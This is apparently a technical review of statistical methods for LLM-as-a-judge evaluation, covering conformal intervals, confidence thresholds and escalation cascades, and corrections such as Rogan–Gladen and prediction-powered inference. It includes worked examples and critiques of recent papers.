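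If people can give only whole numbers, the interval from 2.8 to 5 contains the ratings 3, 4 and 5, so the developer can write it as 3 to 5 without changing which ratings it contains. Rounding the lower end down to 2 instead makes the interval wider, but can only raise the chance that it contains the human rating.

The guarantee is that at least 90% of intervals will contain the human rating, on average across new responses and across the labelled sets the developer might have collected. Coverage can be lower for some kinds of response. Suppose 90% of the responses are summaries, on which the judge is never more than 1 point off, and 10% are poems, on which it is always 2 points off. A margin of 1 point then covers 90% of the responses but none of the poems.

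The guarantee also doesn't mean that coverage will be exactly 90% for any one labelled set. With 99 labels, the true coverage is typically about 3 points above or below the target. The guarantee fails if the new responses differ from the labelled ones. For example, if the developer starts grading a model that writes longer answers, and the judge scores long answers too high, the errors grow while the margin stays the same. The developer could detect this only by collecting new human labels.

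### How well the intervals work for LLM judges

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested nine conformal methods with three LLM judges, which rated summaries and step-by-step reasoning from 1 to 5. For each test, the researchers built the intervals from half the human-labelled items, checked them on the other half, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

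Some methods use the judge's probabilities for the possible scores to set wider intervals for more doubtful scores, whereas a fixed margin is the same for every score. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), for example, predicts a low and a high end for the likely human rating, then adjusts both by a margin based on errors on labelled items. CHR works from an estimated histogram of human ratings, and R2CCP divides the scale into small bins and estimates the probability of each.

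The table gives the average interval width and the coverage for these three methods, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The target coverage was 90%, and the widest possible interval is 4 points.

| Rated quality or test | R2CCP | CQR | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.69, 91% | 1.15, 94% | 0.67, 89% |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.92, 89% | 1.44, 93% | 0.94, 89% |
| Summaries: relevance | 1.97, 90% | 2.09, 91% | 1.74, 83% |
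| Summaries: coherence | 2.62, 90% | 2.87, 93% | 2.41, 83% |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 2.96, 86% | 3.53, 95% | 2.54, 73% |
| Reasoning: DROP | 2.43, 85% | 3.82, 97% | 1.86, 69% |

R2CCP had the best balance of width and coverage. Rounding the ends of its intervals to nearby possible ratings raised coverage to 91–93% on summaries and 87–90% on the four reasoning tests. But many of the intervals from these methods are too wide to be very useful. CQR's intervals on DROP, with an average width of 3.82, rule out almost no ratings. Even R2CCP's intervals on coherence, with an average width of 2.62, would often leave open whether a summary was good or bad.

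CHR's 69% coverage is harder to explain. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning tests, with about 200 items each, were too small, but a small labelled set should make coverage vary more between splits without lowering its average. More likely, something broke the conditions of the guarantee, such as using the same labels to fit the intervals and to measure their errors. Whatever the cause, it makes sense to check any conformal method on labelled items that weren't used to build its intervals.

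Sheng and colleagues read narrow intervals as a sign that the judge is certain, but an interval can also be narrow because people give nearly everything the same rating. This seems to be the case for fluency. GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were almost 2 points off on average, yet R2CCP's intervals were less than 1 point wide. R2CCP had learned from the labels roughly where human ratings fall, which it can do even when the judge adds little information.

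This also explains why the midpoint of an interval can be a better score than the judge's own. For fluency, using midpoints cut the average error from 1.98 to 0.49. But the midpoints' rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for the mean of the judge's distribution, so they corrected the level of the scores far more than the order. The comparison also favours midpoints because, unlike the judge's own scores, they draw on human labels. A simple correction formula fitted to the same labels might do as well.

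Showing the interval to the judge worked less well. In the examples that Sheng and colleagues examined, the judge often kept a score that lay outside the interval, partly because it could give only whole numbers. When they allowed fractions, it usually moved the score to the nearest end of the interval, for instance from 4 to 4.33 when the interval was 4.33 to 5.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extends the method to several judges. It gives each judge its own interval, then takes weighted averages of the lower ends and the upper ends to form a shared interval. If three equally weighted judges have intervals of 2 to 4, 2.5 to 4.5 and 3 to 5, the shared interval is 2.5 to 4.5. The method then uses a separate labelled set to measure how far human ratings fall outside the shared intervals. If covering 90% of those ratings requires a margin of 0.3 at each end, the final interval is 2.2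 to 4.8.

The last step should restore 90% coverage, but in Liu's results it often doesn't. With CHR on CosmosQA, the panel's coverage was 74.0%. The three judges alone had 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%, an average of 74.1%, and the panel's other results are also close to its members' average. The single-judge figures exactly match those of Sheng and colleagues, although Liu describes a different data split. The idea is sound, but these results are not good evidence that it works, and I don't expect a panel to fix a method that fails with one judge.

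### Deciding which verdicts to accept

An interval shows how uncertain a score is, but not how to act on that uncertainty. Selective judging adds a rule, which is to accept the verdict if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise to abstain, look up evidence, or ask a stronger judge or a person.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced this approach for LLM judges, with a guarantee that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user chooses. Its system starts with cheap judges and calls stronger ones only when necessary. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The system exceeded 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons, even though it used models as small as Mistral-7B.

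Developers choose the threshold using a human-labelled set. Suppose the set has 200 comparisons and the developer wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. A low error count may be luck, so the developer then computes a 95% upper bound on the true error rate, usually with the Clopper–Pearson formula for yes-or-no outcomes.

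| Minimum confidence | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 12 | 8% | 13% |

The developer chooses 0.90. The looser threshold of 0.80 also has an observed error rate below 10%, but its true rate could easily be above that. This rule is very strict when the labelled set is small. Even with no errors, it takes 29 accepted verdicts to bring the upper bound below 10%.

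The bound holds for a threshold chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the loosest one makes a low count more likely to occur by chance. A common safeguard is to start with a strict threshold, loosen it step by step, and stop at the first one that fails.

SCOPE, the method that Badshah and colleagues use with confidence averaged over both response orders, has a more permissive rule than Clopper–Pearson. With a 10% limit on the error rate, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 to a balance, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the balance must reach at least 1. This allows 9 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, where the Clopper–Pearson rule allows 4. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, because SCOPE keeps the error rate under the limit on average over possible labelled sets, while Clopper–Pearson aims to do so for 95% of them.

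In tests on three sets of human preferences, SCOPE's error rate was 9.7–9.9% with a limit of 10%, and it accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods. Averaging over both answer orders helps because it lowers confidence in verdicts that depend on position, so more of them fall below the threshold.

The share of verdicts that pass a strict threshold depends heavily on the task. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. At a threshold of 0.95, Jev kept 28% of cases when checking answers and was right on 99.2% of them. When comparing responses, it kept 38% and was right on 86.7%. When rating responses on a scale, it kept only 1.7% and was still wrong on almost a third of them.

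A stricter threshold does not always help, either. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a panel of LLM judges predicted which of two versions would win an A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions to different users. Agreement with the real results, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.14 over all tests. It was 0.29 on the 49% of tests where the winning margin in votes was at least 0.6, and 0.27 on the 25% where the vote was unanimous. The intervals are wide, so requiring unanimity may not be worse than requiring a margin of 0.6, but there is no sign that it is better.

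### Looking up evidence

If a judge is uncertain only because it lacks a fact, abstaining gives up a verdict it might have reached by looking the fact up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had small judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct without seeing a reference answer. When a judge's confidence was too low, the system searched the web for the question, added the top three results to the prompt and asked the judge again. If the second verdict didn't pass its own confidence threshold, the system abstained.

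The table shows the share of verdicts accepted in four of the 32 combinations of test, judge and answering model. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers in all four.

| Test | Judge | 20% error limit, no search | 20% limit, with search | 10% limit, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 100% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% | 2% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 4% | 100% | 1% |
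| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 85% | 30% |

Searching helped greatly at the 20% limit, but that limit allows one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong. At 10%, the system accepted almost no verdicts from some judges. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every combination. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a limit of 20%, for example, the error rate was 16% on TriviaQA, where the system accepted every verdict, and 18% on HotpotQA, where it accepted 74%.

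The extra work depends on how often the system has to search. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of cases without searching and Qwen3-4B only 9%. The thresholds are chosen to maximize the number of accepted verdicts, regardless of how many searches that takes, so other thresholds might require less work. Qwen3-14B could have accepted well over 80% of TriviaQA verdicts at the same limit with no searches.

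Searching also made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases, which is why the second threshold matters. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches about three months later, fewer than half of the top pages were the same, but the original thresholds still kept error rates under the limits.

Two details weaken the guarantee. The system tries every pair of thresholds on the same labels, and only a more conservative variant corrects for that. For the main results, the labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference. The limit therefore applies to disagreement with that model and doesn't account for the model's own mistakes.

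### Calling a stronger judge

A cascade sends uncertain cases to a more expensive judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the expensive one. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, and GPT-6 cost $12.18. Jev compared each pair of responses in both orders, and the pair went to GPT-6 if Jev's average confidence was below a threshold.

Li and colleagues fixed a threshold of 0.9 before testing the cascade on pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. For two further tests, they ran the cascade live with stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, using 100 labelled pairs to choose each one.

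| Test | Accepted from Jev | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o responses | 35% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| PPE | 32% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude responses | 11% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 closely everywhere, but saved little where Jev was weak. The cascade's small lead on RewardBench may not be real. A researcher who checked disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts sided with GPT-6 in 17 of 29 disagreements and with Jev in 5, so the benchmark's labels seem to overstate Jev's accuracy.

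Choosing GPT-6 also makes the savings look larger, because GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate on these benchmarks at half the price. A cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 still cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 alone, with almost the same accuracy. However, Li and colleagues calculated this on the same items they used to examine the thresholds.

Their method of choosing a threshold is useful for other cascades. They wanted the cheapest threshold that would lose at most 2 points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. When they chose it using only the measured loss on about 100 labelled pairs, it broke that limit in 40–50% of simulations. Requiring the pessimistic end of the loss's confidence interval to stay within the limit reduced this to about 5%. On PPE, for example, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly 2 points on the labelled pairs, but the true loss could plausibly have been as high as 4.3, so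 the stricter rule chose 0.95.

### Asking for help during training

The same idea can reduce the cost of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from the scores its responses receive from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences. Reward models are fast but unreliable on unfamiliar material. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) passed a reward model's uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model.

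The reward model compares two responses and estimates how far the comparison lies from its training data. Only this kind of uncertainty triggers a call to DeepSeek-R1. A comparison can also be uncertain because people disagree about which response is better, but a stronger judge can't resolve that disagreement.

On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right on 87.3% of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 24% to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 90.6%, while sending the same number chosen at random raised it to 88.2%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs, but random selection with about the same total running time still reached only 89.1%.

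The effect on the trained model was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for response length.

| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 18.3%, the most uncertain | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
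| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Consulting DeepSeek-R1 on uncertain comparisons gave the best result on all three tests, but the paper reports no intervals. With 500 prompts, an Arena-Hard win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, more than the 1.7-point gain over never consulting it. Sending DeepSeek-R1 a random 6.4% of comparisons lowered the win rate by 1.6 points, to 26.5%, although it is the better judge. If that drop is noise, the gain could be noise too. The method clearly improves the reward signal, but these results don't establish that it produces a better model.

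### Confident errors stay hidden

None of these systems rechecks a verdict when the judge is confidently wrong. How much this matters depends on the judge. When Li and colleagues ran each judge once per pair on JudgeBench, 12% of Jev's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A cascade that started with Gemini and used the same threshold would therefore miss most of Gemini's errors.

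How well a confidence threshold works also depends on the material. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, Jev's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. On a set of general responses with no reference text, Jev was right only 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and no threshold can help there because its confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all.

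Passing confident errors on to an LLM judge might not fix them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human ratings and looked at how three inexpensive LLM judges had rated the same items. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it 94.8% of the time.

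Some of these may not be plain errors. On the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked rating conventions that the human raters knew. But whether the judges or the labels were wrong, a second LLM judge would rarely have changed the result.

As a result, cascades in this study saved money but added little accuracy. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. When the second stage was an inexpensive LLM judge, none of these cascades beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen on the test items.

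Li and colleagues' results are more favourable, probably because many of their tasks can be checked step by step, and reasoning helps judges most on such tasks. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. But both judges can share a misleading preference when they rate the quality of an essay.

An error limit also doesn't control which model the errors favour. Suppose a system accepts 700 of 1,000 comparisons with a 5% error rate, and people correctly judge the other 300. If all 35 errors favour the model with longer responses, its win rate is 3.5 points too high, even though the system has met its limit. Leaving out the 300 uncertain comparisons would make the score more misleading, because it would then cover only the comparisons the judge was confident about.

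The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the accepted verdicts as well as the uncertain ones. If 2% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Estimating how often such errors occur and whether they favour one model requires a larger sample.

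## Correcting an overall score for the judge's errors

The human labels that conformal prediction uses to put a margin around each score can also correct the judge's average score over the whole test, without anyone having to find the individual errors. But the correction makes the average less precise, sometimes so much that the developer would do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels.

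### From the reported pass rate to the true one

Suppose a judge passes or fails each response. Its sensitivity is the share of truly good responses that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly bad ones that it fails. The reported pass rate p combines the good responses that the judge rightly passes with the bad ones that it wrongly passes. If θ is the true share of good responses, then:

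p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. The whole formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

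If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 70% of a model's responses, J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 66.7%. This can be checked with 900 responses, of which 600 are good. The judge passes 540 of the good ones and 90 of the 300 bad ones, which makes 630, or 70%.

The bias depends on the graded model's true rate. This judge would give 60% to a model with a true rate of 50%, 75% to a model at 75%, and 84% to a model at 90%. It overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, so the true gap of 40 points between the first and last models shrinks to 24. If a judge is equally accurate on two models, the measured gap between them is J times the true gap.

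### The price of the correction

Dividing by J restores the gaps between models, but it also magnifies the noise. On 1,000 responses, a reported rate of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. The correction raises it to 2.4 points with a J of 0.6, and would raise it to 7.2 points with a J of 0.2.

Those figures assume that the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice they come from a human-labelled set and have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at ICML, build an interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty. It rests on this variance:

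variance of θ = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge has graded, m₀ is the number of bad responses in the human-labelled set, and m₁ is the number of good ones. With 100 of each, the standard error in the example doubles from 2.4 to 4.8 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 57% to 76%. Grading more responses with the judge could not bring the standard error below 4.2 points, because that much comes from the human labels.

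Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples, such as by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating sensitivity and specificity. They simulated this same judge with 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the bias was small.

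The interval can sometimes be shortened by choosing which responses people label. If most responses are good, errors in the estimated sensitivity matter more than errors in the specificity, so it makes sense to label more good responses. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of perhaps ten responses of each kind and then aim for:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) )

In the example, the rule gives 85 bad responses and 115 good ones, which is barely better than an even split. For a model with a true rate of 90%, it gives about 50 bad and 150 good, and the part of the standard error that comes from the human labels falls from 4.6 to 3.8 points. Nobody knows which responses are good until people label them, so the rule is most useful when a developer can draw on responses that already have labels.

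But 200 human labels are also enough to estimate the pass rate without a judge. If people label a random sample of 200 responses and 66.7% are good, the standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 200), or 3.3 percentage points. That is smaller than the 4.2 points the corrected judge would have even with unlimited verdicts.

Lee and colleagues work out when correcting the judge's scores beats using human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and just above that level the correction helps only when the true rate is close to 50%. At 90%, it helps for true rates between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, for rates between 6% and 94%.

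They then estimated the sensitivity and specificity of seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, using comparisons between the old model Alpaca-13B and other models. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the easier AlpacaEval data, even GPT-4.1-mini met it. Better judges may still not meet it on Chatbot Arena, because each label there is one user's vote and users often disagree.

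### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates the judge's average error directly:

PPI estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled responses + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose people pass 64% of 200 labelled responses. The judge passes 68% of the same responses and 70% of 10,000 others. The judge's pass rate on the labelled set is 4 points too high, so the PPI estimate is 70 − 4 = 66%.

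Another way to see this is to start from the human average of 64%. The judge passes 2 points fewer of the labelled responses than of the others, which suggests that the labelled ones were slightly worse than usual. PPI therefore raises the human average by 2 points. A later version, PPI++, raises it by only part of that difference:

PPI++ estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled responses − judge's average on the labelled ones)

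With λ = 0 this is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. When the unlabelled set is large, it equals the covariance of the verdicts and the labels divided by the variance of the verdicts. For the judge with a J of 0.6, λ is about 0.6, so the estimate in this example is 65.2%. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero, so the PPI++ estimate is close to the human average.

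The table compares the methods for a true rate of 66.7%, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, calculated from the large-sample formulas.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.6 | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
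| Rogan–Gladen | 17.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PPI | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| PPI++ | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail verdicts in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method of this kind can be. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

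The researchers also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as the human-labelled set and hid the rest.

The uncorrected win rate was unreliable. For the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts never contained the true win rate. The interval from GPT-5.2's verdicts nearly always did, but only because that judge's errors happened to cancel out. The 90% intervals from PPI++ had about the right coverage and averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96, out of a possible 100, for Rogan–Gladen.

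Even the PPI++ intervals are no better than the human labels alone could have given. Each set had only 41 to 49 labels, which by the usual formula give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide at a win rate near 50%. The judges were too inaccurate to add much, with estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46.

When the judge gives scores instead of passes and fails, Chen and colleagues replace each score with the average human rating of the labelled responses that received it. If people give an average of 3.2 to the responses that the judge scores 4, every 4 counts as 3.2. The method then adds the average remaining error on the labelled set, as PPI does. This gives shorter intervals than PPI++ when a one-point step in the judge's score corresponds to a larger change in human ratings at one end of the scale than at the other.

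### Accepting a little bias for less variance

With few human labels, a slightly biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) starts from maximum likelihood, which finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. This is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, but in small ones it can give implausible error rates for the judge.

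The paper's method, constrained maximum likelihood, only allows judge error rates within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels, and this interval narrows as the number of labels grows. Suppose people find 20 unsafe responses and the judge has flagged 16 of them. The method then considers only detection rates between roughly 67% and 87%. If the judge had flagged 160 out of 200, the range would be 76% to 83%.

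In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the constraint lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Collecting about 10% more human labels would have a similar effect, since the squared error of an unbiased estimate is inversely proportional to the number of labels. Dividing the responses into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group lowered the squared error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce, similar to the effect of about 40% more labels. Grouping can help even when the judge's confidence is poorly calibrated.

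The method has a weaker theoretical basis than PPI++. Shen and colleagues analyse the bias for fixed error rates, but not for intervals that come from the same labels as the estimate. For fixed rates, they show that a wrong assumption causes a bias that more data won't remove.

When failures are rare, the corrected score depends most on the assumed false-alarm rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. It flags 18 + 49 = 67 responses, and correcting for these error rates gives the true rate of 2%. A developer who assumes a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% gets 3.1%, which is more than 50% too high. Assuming that the judge catches 80% of unsafe responses instead of 90% only changes the result to 2.3%.

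### When two models share one human-labelled set

The Rogan–Gladen estimator's one advantage over PPI is that it can reuse labels from a different set of responses. Suppose a developer has labels for an old model whose responses are good 50% of the time and wants to grade a new one whose responses are good 80% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both. It passes 60% of the old responses, 10 points too many, and 78% of the new ones, 2 points too few.

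PPI would subtract the old error of 10 points and report 68% for the new model. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 80%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, despite its wider intervals. But the result depends on the judge being equally accurate on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen if it isn't.

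Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the answer key instead of human labels, with one-third of the questions as the labelled set and two-thirds as the test set.

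For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the labels for Qwen alone and applied them to both models. This imitates a developer who has labels for an existing model and wants to test a challenger without collecting more. PPI++ had the same total number of labels, but they covered both models' answers to half as many questions.

The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

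| Subject | Judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
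| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to +1.1) | +1.0 (−7.6 to +9.6) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to +10.8) | +5.5 (−3.9 to +14.8) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the uncorrected scores put it behind, and the shared correction widened the gap to 33 or 21.8 points, with intervals well away from zero. When two models share a sensitivity and specificity, the corrected gap is the reported gap divided by J. For Mistral Large, J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so the reported gap of −12.7 points became about −33.

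The judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction assumed that the judge would pass nearly all correct answers from either model, so it treated the correct Gemma 3 answers that the judge rejected, about a quarter of them, as wrong. It estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%.

Both judges had the same sensitivity of 74.6% on Gemma 3's biology answers, which suggests that something in the answers caused it. The judges had to fail any answer with inaccurate or insufficient reasoning, while the answer key only recorded whether the final letter was right. So if a judge failed a correct letter because it came with too little reasoning, that would count as the judge's error. Fiedler doesn't test this explanation, but a shared correction would be inaccurate whatever the cause.

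Using a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each model, with twice as many labels in total, removed the confident wrong answer but made the estimates almost uninformative. With Mistral Large, the biology estimate was −0.2 points and its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. J on Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09, so the correction multiplied every error by about 11.

The PPI++ interval missed the true lead in one of the eight cases, while the shared correction's interval missed it in six. In biology, PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. With twice as many labels, the estimates hardly changed, but the intervals narrowed and excluded the true value for both judges.

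Fiedler describes these estimates as biased upwards, but much of the error seems to come from an unlucky choice of labelled questions. The published sensitivities and specificities match a labelled set of 239 biology questions on which Gemma 3 got 193 right and Qwen 163, so Gemma 3 led by 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. A good judge would have shown that the labelled questions were unusual, and PPI++ would have adjusted for it, but these judges were too inaccurate. The misses in biology all come from the same draw of questions, so they are weak evidence against PPI++.

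In mathematics, the uncorrected scores and the shared correction both put Gemma 3 clearly behind, although the two models were practically equal and both judges were moderately accurate on both of them. The other two subjects show that an uncorrected score can be right by accident. In law, Mistral Large overestimated both models by nearly the same amount, so the errors cancelled in the comparison.

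Changing the estimator would not make sharing labels safe. Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator when it has to use another model's labels. The judge shrinks the gap to J times its true size, and any method that relies on shared labels has to divide by J to restore it.

### Checking whether labels can be shared

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected score. The first is to estimate J for each model, with an interval, to see whether the correction will be stable. The second is to estimate ΔJ, the difference between the two models' J values. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the models should not share labels.

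In biology, ΔJ was −0.29 for Mistral Large and −0.35 for Gemma 4, and neither interval came close to zero, which was a clear warning against sharing the correction. In mathematics, ΔJ was −0.12 and −0.03, and both intervals included zero, but the shared correction still failed. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't show that sharing is safe, as Fiedler also stresses.

A difference in the judge's sensitivity between two models can be too small for the labels to detect but large enough to distort the corrected score. Suppose the developer labels 100 good responses from each model, and the judge's sensitivity is about 0.9. The estimated difference in sensitivity has a margin of about 8 points, so a real difference of 8 points could easily go unnoticed. With a J of 0.6 and a true rate of 66.7%, that difference would shift the corrected score by about 9 points.

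Fiedler's formula for the bias also shows a weakness of ΔJ. If the model without labels has a true rate of θ, the bias in its corrected score is:

bias = [ θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity) ] / J

Each difference is the other model's value minus the labelled model's, and J is the labelled model's value. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the labelled model, but 0.8 for both on the other model. J is 0.6 for both models, so ΔJ is zero. If the other model's true rate is 60%, the judge passes 56% of its responses, and the shared correction gives 43%.

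Something similar happened in engineering. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 5.5 points higher on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, and its specificity was 15.9 points lower. These differences partly cancel in J, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. But both raise Gemma 3's score, and the shared correction gave it a lead of 20.8 points instead of 1.2. The developer could have noticed the problem from the interval for the difference in specificity, which ran from −24.5 to −7.3 and so excluded zero. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately therefore seems better than relying on ΔJ.

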